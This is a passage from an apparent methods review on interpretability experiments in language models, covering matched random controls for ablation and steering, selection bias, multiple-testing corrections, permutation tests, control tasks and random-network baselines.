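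Next, the experimenters took the 150 most enriched features in each layer and removed each one's contribution on fresh text. They counted a feature as supported if the model's prediction error rose more for the named token than elsewhere, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 features they could test and match, 45% were supported. For each feature, they also tested three others from the same layer with similar firing rates and strengths but different names. A majority of the three passed in only 0.5% of these groups. When they used one matched feature instead of three, 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance.

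The gap is too large to be explained by the general disturbance from removing an active feature, so enrichment is quite informative about what a feature does. But it is far from enough to support a causal claim about any particular feature, because more than half of the most enriched features failed the causal test.

The ablation test itself may have caused some of the failures. It was checked by removing the direction in which the named token's score rises fastest, which should hurt predictions of that token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In one layer of Pythia-410M, removing the direction hurt predictions of the named token *less* than predictions of other tokens in 93% of cases, so failing the test there is weak evidence that a feature has no influence. In Pythia-160M alone, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched ones.

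The experimenters also switched each feature on where it was normally inactive. This test supported 65% of the features, although it had no matched comparison, and 30% failed both this test and ablation. A feature that fails ablation may still have an effect that a different intervention would reveal, as happened with the coordinates for Spanish gender.

The matched features were all named for other tokens, so the experiment gives little evidence about localisation. As with correlated neighbours, a stricter control would be the next most enriched feature for the *same* token.

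### Interpretability and steering

An accurate description of a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature influences the model's behaviour either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. It scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions predicted when the SAE's features fired, and its usefulness for steering by how well amplifying those features brought the described concepts into the steered model's replies.

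The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and seemed to disappear among the densest.

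These scores are averages over many features, so they don't show how well one feature's interpretability predicts how well it steers. But one would expect a weak link, since the features that respond to a concept are not always the ones that promote it. The features that most changed the model's confidence steered better, but among them the correlation fell to about zero. Part of that fall could be because these features differed less in how well they steered.

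### Rivals for a causal claim

Neither random selection nor an L1 probe uses causal information, so a study that claims to have found the units that cause a behaviour also needs to beat a baseline that does.

Attribution estimates each neuron's influence on a behaviour with little extra compute. Ablating each of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately on 1,000 prompts would take 348 million runs. Attribution needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons.

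An experimenter could build the comparison like this:

1. Fix the edit and the output before choosing any units. A ranking for ablation may be wrong for steering, and a ranking for one answer may be wrong for another.
2. On the training prompts, multiply each candidate unit's edit by the gradient and average the results. Keep the k units with the largest effects in the intended direction.
3. Choose k units with an L1 probe and k at random, from the same candidates and the same prompts.
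4. Apply the edit to every set on held-out prompts, and measure the real change in the behaviour.

If the targeted units beat the L1 units but not the attribution units, they influence the behaviour more than one would expect of units that merely predict it well, but the method that found them adds nothing to a standard gradient calculation. If they beat both, the method has found something that the gradient calculation missed, perhaps because the units work together or because the edit is too strong for a first-order estimate. To check whether the edit is too strong, the experimenter can average the gradient over several steps of the edit, or ablate the few hundred highest-ranked units one at a time on the training prompts.

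One objection is that attribution selects for the largest effect, which may come from a unit that disrupts everything. A method meant to find a specific mechanism could choose a unit with a smaller effect and still be right. Measuring a more specific output addresses this objection. One example is the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verbs in Arora and colleagues' agreement test, which a general disturbance should affect much less than it affects either score.

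Attribution can also reveal substitutes that an L1 probe leaves out. With the French neurons, the L1 probe keeps A and drops B. But each adds 2 points to the total, so attribution gives −2 as the effect of ablating either one, and they tie for first in the ranking. This works only if the experimenter takes the gradient of the total. If they instead took the gradient of the probability of a French reply, and that probability were already close to 1, both gradients would be nearly zero and the ranking could miss A and B.

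## Matching the intervention in size, place and side effects

Ablating nine random neurons is usually a much smaller edit than ablating nine selected ones. If ablating the selected neurons has the larger effect, the reason may be the size of the edit rather than the choice of neurons.

### Why random ablation is often too gentle

When an experimenter zeroes a neuron, the size of the edit to the residual stream is

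|activation| × length of the output vector

Suppose a selected neuron has an activation of 4 on the relevant text and an output vector of length 0.5. Zeroing it moves the residual stream by 2. A typical random neuron might have an activation of 0.05 on the same text. If its output vector is just as long, zeroing it moves the stream by 0.025, 80 times less.

Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the size of a joint edit is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared individual sizes. Ten of these selected neurons give an edit of size 6.3, and ten of the random ones give 0.08. Reaching 6.3 would take 64,000 random neurons.

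These values are invented, but most neurons really are nearly silent on any token, which is why Tigges and colleagues could ablate the weakest 92.2% of activations with so little harm. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B for the gate value, which the MLP multiplies by a second number to get a neuron's activation. The gate was positive on only about 25% of tokens, and it cannot fall below −0.28 because of the model's activation function. Rankings based on contribution to the output favour active neurons by design, which makes the mismatch worse.

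Zeroing can also change the selected neurons too little. The same study found 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that behaved differently on English than on six other languages. Zeroing them raised the model's prediction error on English by only 0.011, but setting them to their average on the other languages raised it by 1.466. Their activations on English were already close to zero on average, so zeroing barely changed them. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network, and they repeated their main experiments with averages instead.

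### What to match

Each property that an experimenter matches rules out a different explanation of the result.

| Match | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of units | Editing any k units would have had this effect |
| Layer | Units at this depth matter more, whatever they respond to |
| Firing rate | The selected units are active on more tokens, so the edit changes more of the text |
| Mean activation when active | The edit is larger on the tokens where it applies |
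| Size of the edit in the residual stream | Any push of this size would have had this effect |
| Effect on unrelated text | The edit disturbs the model in general |

The choice of layers can greatly change an intervention's effect. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from a small model, and the damage varied widely between draws because some included critical early layers.

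Matching firing rate and mean activation, as in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), usually brings the sizes of the edits closer together. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches size directly by adding random SAE features until the combined edit is as long as the targeted one, within a set tolerance. The random set may then contain many more features than the targeted set. Making each random unit's edit larger instead can keep the number equal, but it may push quiet units far outside their usual range. Both methods are worth trying because they fail in different ways.

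Individual weights can be matched in the same way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared the effect of pruning 1,000 selected weights with that of pruning 1,000 random ones. It sorted the weights in each matrix into ten groups by magnitude and drew as many random weights from each group as there were selected weights in it.

Controls can be matched too closely to the selected neurons. Neurons that fire as often and as strongly on French text as the selected French neurons may well be French neurons too. If editing them has the same effect, this undermines the localisation claim but not the causal claim. To test the causal claim, it is better to pick random neurons with matching firing rates on general text, then scale their edit to be as large on French text as the edit to the selected neurons.

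### A displacement-matched control for language neurons

The language-neuron study tested whether the size of its edits could explain their effects. The experimenters selected 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations on one language overlapped least with their activations on six others. To test the French neurons, for example, they set each one to its average on the other languages. The neurons were selected for the gap between French and the other languages, and the edit shifts them by that gap, so a large effect might only reflect a large shift.

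The comparison neurons were chosen at random from outside the selected groups, with as many in each layer as the selected neurons. Each was moved away from its average on the target language by as many standard deviations as the selected neurons were, between 1.6 and 2.2 depending on the language. The table shows the rise in prediction error, averaged over the seven languages.

| Edit | Target language | Other languages |
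|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random neurons, same shift | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Random neurons, half the shift | 0.006 | not given |

Intervening on the selected neurons raised log perplexity on the target language by 1.198, which multiplies perplexity by 3.3. Random neurons raised it by 0.013, which increases perplexity by about 1%. The random neurons had about 1% of the selected neurons' effect, and they did no more harm to the target language than to the others. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the rises on the target language were 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones.

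The half-size shift tested for a *dose response*, an effect that grows with the size of the edit. The study concludes that the random neurons have none, but the damage from shifting them fell by about half when the shift was halved, as it would if damage were proportional to the shift. The stronger point is that the damage was tiny at both sizes. If it did grow in proportion, the random neurons would need a shift about 90 times as large to match the selected ones.

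Shifting neurons by the same number of standard deviations can still change the residual stream by different amounts. The selected French neurons averaged 1.13 on French and −0.03 on the other languages, a shift of 1.16. A random neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move by only about 0.2. This difference could explain part of the gap in damage, though probably not a factor of 90. Matching the length of the combined edit would show how much of the gap it explains.

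The edits themselves also partly cause the difference in selectivity. On Spanish text, a French neuron is already near its average for the other languages, so setting it to that average changes little. A random neuron has much the same average in every language, so its edit is about as large on Spanish as on French. A stricter test would shift the French neurons by the same amount on all seven languages. If performance still fell most on French, edit size could not explain the difference, and the neurons would matter more for French.

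### Grammar neurons with a weaker control

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, matched only the number of neurons in each layer. They gave Llama 3 8B incomplete sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to each prediction. For each layer and word class, they kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often, then discarded those that appeared about equally often for all four classes, relative to how common each class was.

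This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Ablating them changed the word class of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. But only the selected neurons had been filtered for how much they contribute to the output, so influential neurons with nothing to do with grammar might also have changed the word class more often than random ones.

The study's selection process would have supplied a better control. Its final filter discarded 1,395 of 6,623 neurons because they were influential but not clearly tied to any word class. Saki Norouzi and colleagues could have ablated these and compared the effect with that of ablating an equal number of the neurons they kept, matched by layer. A clear difference would have been evidence that the link to grammar mattered, rather than influence in general.

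The outcome measure has a similar weakness, because a badly damaged model would also often predict a word of a different class. The class changed least often for nouns (22.3%) and most often for adjectives (59.2%). This would fit a damaged model that defaults to common nouns, but it could also have other explanations. Measuring the model's error on ordinary text would have shown how badly the ablation damaged it.

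### General damage as a rival explanation

An edit can break a behaviour by damaging the whole model. This problem arose in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used the activations of six language models to predict the brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the 1% of parameters that mattered most across the three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%.

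The same kind of lesion raised the perplexity of one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to 3.8 million. Picking each token uniformly at random would give a perplexity of only about 152,000, the size of the model's vocabulary. It isn't surprising that the damaged model's activations no longer predict brain activity, and almost any measure of language ability would have collapsed too.

Cui and colleagues also ablated random parameters, but they accept that this doesn't rule out general damage. They propose varying the share of parameters removed and adding *performance-matched* controls, which remove other parameters until the model's language ability has fallen by the same amount. If both lesions raised perplexity from 6.75 to 8, say, but only the core lesion made the brain predictions much worse, general damage could not explain the difference. The lesions would have to be small, because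 comparing two models with perplexities in the millions would show very little.

Their language-specific lesions are more informative. Removing parameters that matter mainly for French made predictions worse for French listeners in particular, and the model as a whole still worked. A performance-matched control would help here too, because any lesion that made the model worse at French might have the same effect on French listeners.

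Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, matched lesions by the amount of damage they caused. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix at a time in five small models and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, such as repetition or unclear meaning. Attention and MLP lesions produced somewhat different mixtures of symptoms, even when the total number of symptoms was similar, so the difference was not only due to one kind of lesion doing more harm.

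### Why the control needs an unrelated task

An off-target measure is needed to tell a specific effect from general damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used storytelling tasks to search for lesions, then gave the lesioned models 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition. Their median score was 4, compared with 8.5 for the intact models, and 41 of the 54 lesions lowered the model's score by at least two items. Someone who had tested only storytelling might have concluded that the lesions affected only storytelling.

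The side effects a study finds also depend on which off-target tasks it tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, using the difference between average activations on contrasting examples. The steering strengths were chosen to limit the loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the middle of three limits, the chosen edits still lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 10.2 points on average and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.6%. The maths figure is noisy because the test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 edits caused a clear drop. Perplexity rose more for larger edits, which suggests that part of the harm came from their size.

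In steering experiments, researchers can easily give a random direction the same length as the learned one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that pushing a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal length. But random directions can have effects too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events, and a random direction reduced the share of such events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. Measured against the random direction, the learned one raised the share by 23.7 points at the lower strength and 33.9 at the higher. A comparison with the unsteered model would have shown a smaller effect.

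A random direction of equal length may still disturb the model less than a learned one, because networks are insensitive to many directions. Raj therefore also matched the side effects, scaling each random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on prompts about other behaviours roughly as much as the learned direction did. On new examples, the learned directions shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the matched random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that general disturbance does not explain the learned directions' effect, at least for the kind of prompt used in the matching.

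Another of Raj's controls randomly swaps the two sides of each contrasting pair before averaging, which often fails to remove the direction's meaning. If every pair differs by a common part g plus noise, random swaps cancel much of both, so the result can still point largely along g or directly away from it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that about a quarter of such directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the target direction. Every one that beat the target's average effect had a cosine above 0.8, so it was close to the target direction itself. Experimenters who use this control should report the cosines alongside the effects.

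### Units that matter for everything

Some units pass the random control because the whole model depends on them. According to *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), ablating a small set of "keystone" neurons makes a language model collapse, while ablating the same number of random neurons, or of neurons with unusually large weights, does much less harm. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could easily mistake keystone neurons for arithmetic neurons.

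SAE features have a subtler version of this problem. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens. These *massive activations* can put up to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's error rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, the top-ranked features were less reproducible than random ones. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

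This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Call it p, and let q be a direction at right angles to it. An SAE could represent a signal of 120p with one feature along p, or with two features that each have an activation of 100:

100(0.6p + 0.8q) + 100(0.6p − 0.8q) = 120p

The two features' parts along q cancel. If an experimenter ablates one feature, the remainder is 60p − 80q, which has a large component along q that the original signal lacked. Ablation then does a lot of damage even if q is unrelated to the feature's apparent meaning. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, and this alone caused 88 to 100% of the damage.

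An L1 penalty on the activations discourages such pairs, because it is 200 for the two features together and 120 for the single one. With the penalty added to GPT-2's SAEs, the share of top features that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%. For an existing SAE, leaving out features that align even slightly with the dominant direction is simpler. This removed at most 4% of the features in any model, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

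The new rankings also made interventions more successful in some models. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if it worked when the subject of the sentence changed and had no effect when another noun changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the aligned features raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where massive activations are less dominant, the rate was about 64% with either ranking.

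### A minimal design

An experimenter who wants to make a causal claim about k units could proceed as follows:

1. Pick the targeted units, k units from an L1 probe, and at least 20 random sets of k. Draw the random sets from the same layers and match their firing rates on general text. For SAE features, check first whether any candidates align with a dominant direction.
2. Calculate the size of the targeted edit in the residual stream on held-out prompts, and scale the edits to the other sets to match.
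3. Run every set at several sizes, such as a quarter, a half, one and two times the original edit. An effect that appears only at the largest size may come from pushing the network outside its normal range.
4. Measure the target behaviour, a closely related behaviour that should not change, and the prediction error on ordinary text. For French neurons, Spanish would be a good related test.
5. Include a *positive control*, an edit already known to change the behaviour. For steering, this could be a push along the difference between class means, if earlier work has shown that it succeeds on the same model and task. If even this edit has no effect, the test may be too insensitive to detect anything, and a null result for the targeted units means little.
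6. Plot the effect on the target behaviour against the rise in error on ordinary text, with one curve per set, and compare the sets at equal damage.

Suppose the targeted edit lowers accuracy on French questions by 20 points and raises the error on ordinary text by 2%. If random sets of units, scaled to raise that error by the same amount, lower French accuracy by 3 points, the choice of units is a good candidate for explaining the other 17. If the random sets lower it by 18 points, the targeted units have little specific effect, even if random sets of the same size looked harmless before scaling.

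With 20 random sets, this design has 23 sets of edits at four sizes, or 92 evaluations. If that is too many to run, testing fewer sizes is better than dropping the random sets or the off-target measures.

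## Searching many units for a few: held-out data, shuffled labels and randomised networks

Even when the edits match, selected units have another advantage over random ones. They were chosen from a huge number of candidates for their high scores, and in a large enough search some units score well by luck.

### What a search finds in pure noise

Suppose an experimenter tests each of the 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B for a correlation with the labels of 500 answers, and none of the neurons is related to hallucination. The *p-value* of a result is the chance of getting one at least as extreme when there is no real effect. About one neuron in 1,000, or 348 in all, would therefore pass a threshold of 0.001.

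Without a real effect, correlations across 500 examples have a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. The largest of 348,160 independent correlations is typically about 4.7 standard deviations from zero, which is a correlation of 0.21 and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62. If the experimenter adds up the standardised activations of the nine best neurons, reversing signs where needed, the total has an AUROC of about 0.80 on the same 500 answers but does no better than guessing on new ones. Real neurons are correlated with each other, so there are effectively fewer independent candidates, but even 10,000 would give a best correlation of about 0.18.

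The nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected for TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as the nine noise neurons. But the 0.811 comes from answers that the search had not used, so luck in the search can't explain it.

Interventions have the same problem if the experimenter ranks units by their measured effect. If 300 neurons have no effect on accuracy and each measured effect has a standard error of 1 point, the largest measured drop in accuracy will typically be about 2.8 points.

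This distortion is called *selection bias*, and it can affect comparisons that the search did not use. In a simulation by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The researchers used noisy data to find the places that responded more to A than to D. In the same data, those places also seemed to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01), because the search had favoured places where noise raised the measured response to A. Independent data showed no difference between A and B.

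### Why random units do not correct for the search

In the noise example, nine random neurons would have an AUROC of about 0.56 on the 500 answers if the experimenter also chose their signs to fit the labels. The selected neurons would score 0.24 higher, although no neuron carries signal. Drawing more random sets wouldn't help, because none of them would have gone through the search. On fresh answers both scores fall to 0.5, so a random-k control is fair only if neither set has an advantage from the test data.

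Cross-validation can hide this mistake. It splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. If the experimenter selects the units on all the data beforehand, every test part has already influenced the selection. Genetics researchers ran into this problem when they selected a few genes out of thousands. Ambroise re-examined two published datasets and found that classifiers based on a few genes no longer had zero error once the selection was repeated in every round of cross-validation. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* describes an experiment in which selection bias produced perfect classification of completely fake data.

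### Three sets of data

Separating training from test data is not enough if the experimenter tries several selections and reports the one that does best on the test. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this as a milder form of selection bias. If 20 selections all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02, the best will appear to reach about 0.84. Three sets of data avoid both forms:

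1. On the *selection set*, rank all the candidate units.
2. On the *tuning set*, choose the layer, the budget k, the penalty strength and the ranking method.
3. On the *test set*, score the final units once, along with the random units and the L1 units. Measure the effects of interventions here too.

With little data, an experimenter can use cross-validation instead, as long as each round repeats the selection and tuning using only that round's training data. Each round may then pick different units, so the score measures the selection procedure rather than one particular set of units.

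### Correcting for the number of tests

A test set can show that nine units together predict hallucination. A researcher also needs to correct for the number of tests to claim that each unit on a list predicts it individually.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of neurons tested. For 348,160 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00000014, and with 500 examples a neuron needs a correlation above about 0.23 to pass. Knauer and Rodner use a similar correction in their search for single-concept neurons, but their p-values assume that different neurons' scores are independent, which is false when some neurons are near-copies of others.

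The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of the selected units that are there by luck. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula. Sort the M p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest. The adjusted value for the i-th is

q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of M × p₍ⱼ₎ / j, over all j from i to M

with a maximum of 1. If 1,000 of the 348,160 neurons have a p-value of 0.001 or less, luck alone would supply about 348 of them. The formula gives 348,160 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.35 for the last one, so keeping all 1,000 would mean accepting a false discovery rate of about 35%.

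A correction for multiple testing accounts only for the tests included in it. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) selected a set of neurons for each of 72 labels and compared its steering effect with that of five random sets. The effect was significant for 43 labels before correction, when about four would be expected by chance, and for 42 after it. The correction accounts for testing 72 labels but not for the search that selected each set, so the steering test would still need samples held out from that search.

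*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses synthetic features called *knockoffs* to limit false discoveries when selecting SAE features of the small model Pythia-70M that predict whether a film review is positive. Each feature gets a knockoff with the same correlations to the other features, generated without using the labels. An L1 probe is then trained on the features and knockoffs together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless feature is equally likely to have a positive or negative score, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features.

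The guarantee depends on how well the twins imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew the twins from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for SAE features that are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar also describes as noise the 75% of features that failed the test, but the L1 probe may have dropped some of them because it kept near-copies instead. The study's only accuracy figure, 77.4%, comes from the training data. According to the main text, it is for a probe on all 1,024 features and twins. An unpenalised linear probe could fit about 72% of the study's 4,096 labels using that many inputs of pure noise.

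### Shuffling the labels and searching again

A permutation test measures directly how well a search does without a signal:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the final score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, which breaks any link between activations and labels.
3. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, penalty and units, and record the score.
4. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

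The most common mistake is to shuffle the labels only after selecting the neurons. In the noise example, suppose the experimenter picks nine neurons using the real labels, then shuffles the labels 999 times and refits only the final probe. The shuffled scores centre on about 0.56, so the real score of 0.80 appears highly significant (p = 0.001). If the experimenter also repeats the search for each shuffle, the shuffled scores centre on 0.80 and the real score is no longer significant.

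Several recent studies repeat their selection steps each time they shuffle the labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, refits the probe and picks the best layer again in every shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) chooses the penalty strength again in each of 1,000 shuffles. It also shuffles the labels separately within each scenario, because examples from the same scenario are related.

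Shuffling also handles near-copies better than Bonferroni does. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for properties of questions that predict a language model's errors, describes a rule that applies each shuffle to every candidate and records the largest effect. An effect in the unshuffled data passes if it exceeds that largest effect in 95% of the shuffles. Similar candidates still have similar effects after a shared shuffle, so 1,000 near-copies don't count as 1,000 separate chances of a false positive.

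The main drawback of shuffling labels is the compute it takes. *Excess Separability* uses a probe with squared error and an L2 penalty, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle needs only one multiplication. Logistic probes don't have this shortcut. Using fewer shuffles is still valid, but it limits how small the p-value can get. A brain-imaging study, *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026), used 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

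A low p-value means that the candidates contain some information about the label, but not that every selected unit does or that other units would do worse. Unlike shuffling, the bootstrap keeps the signal and measures how much the selection varies.

The neurons that a search picks for shuffled labels can also serve as a control for interventions. A search may tend to pick very active neurons, or neurons in certain layers, whatever the labels are. A control set chosen with shuffled labels has the same bias, whereas a random set does not.

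### Control tasks

Shuffling rules out luck, but a probe can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence, so "run" might always count as a preposition. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

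| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise almost any assignment of labels to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar.

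Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label the same across sentences, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new text. If they had shuffled the labels of individual examples instead, "run" would have had a new random label each time it appeared, and no probe could have predicted the labels on new sentences.

Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks simply as random labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang but shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. In one of its tasks, probes on the shuffled labels were 49.8% to 50.2% accurate, while the real probes reached almost 100%. This is strong evidence that the real probes' accuracy wasn't luck, but it doesn't test memorisation.

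*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can recognise positions. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detect more than position.

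*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations usually encode the current word, and the control labels depend only on that word, so the activations also contribute to the probe's success. Control tasks matter less for very small selections, because a linear probe on nine units has too few weights to memorise labels for thousands of words. But running the selection on the control task is still worthwhile, because the search may pick units that fire on a few common words.

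### The dead salmon argument

The last row of Hewitt and Liang's table is for a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Its accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points below the 96.6% of ELMo's second layer. Comparing that layer only with guessing would greatly overstate what it had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should routinely make such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple tests, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

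For an AI version, the experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the principal components of every layer with the sentiment of the review. Many correlations had a p-value below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and did not expect these correlations to survive a correction. But a probe on the same activations also did better than chance under cross-validation, which multiple testing does not explain.

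They therefore propose a different test. The experimenter runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculates the p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With 100 random copies, they obtained these results:

- *Sentiment in BERT.* Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
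- *Parts of speech in BERT.* Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- *Locations of places in Pythia-160M.* The random copies kept the trained word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

At a threshold of 0.05, an untrained network can still pass one test in 20 by chance, and testing each layer gives it another chance to pass. The paper's claim that no dead salmons (spurious findings) can remain after this test if the copies have fully random weights is therefore too strong.

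The paper lists several kinds of null model, the altered version that serves as the comparison. Each helps to answer a different question:

| What the experimenter changes | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights become random | Does the result require training at all? |
| All weights except the word vectors become random | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block's weights become random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
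| A random rotation mixes a layer's coordinates | Are the individual neurons special, or only the layer as a whole? |
| A partly trained version replaces the model | How much training does the result require? |
| The labels are shuffled | Could the search have done as well by luck? |

The rotation is especially useful for studies that select a few neurons, because it keeps all the information in the layer but spreads each neuron across all the coordinates. If nine rotated coordinates predict as well as nine neurons, the neurons have no advantage over the rotated coordinates as units.

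### SAE features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. Where the frozen SAEs described earlier had random parts, here the SAE trained normally and the network was random. Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

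- the trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each word vector, so that a word never looked the same twice.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, with 32 features active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

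In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights largely overlapped, and the version with noise inputs scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. A good average score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few words at every depth. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. In the trained model, later layers had features that fired on a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Scoring these broader features separately would better test what training adds.

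### Is a random network's success an error?

The probes and SAEs may not have made a mistake, because a random network still gives each word its own vector and its layers pass much of that information on. The average activation over a review then depends on which words it contains, so a probe can correctly learn that the vector for "awful" indicates a negative review. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be faithfully describing this simple computation. They also found that a random MLP can make word vectors easier to reconstruct from a few features.

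The objection is right. The information is present in the random network, and a detector that uses it may work well on new text, so a good result there does not refute a detection claim. It does show that good detection is not enough to conclude that the network learned the concept or computes it in that layer. For those claims, the relevant number is how much better the detector does on the trained network than on the random one.

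Training may have added something even when probes score about the same on trained and untrained layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer nearly tied with probes on the untrained layers at tagging parts of speech, but did much worse on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer rely less on word identity and more on something the model learned.

Networks with random weights are less useful for testing causal claims. They produce gibberish, so an ablation has no hallucinations or French replies to remove. Matched interventions in the trained network are a better control.

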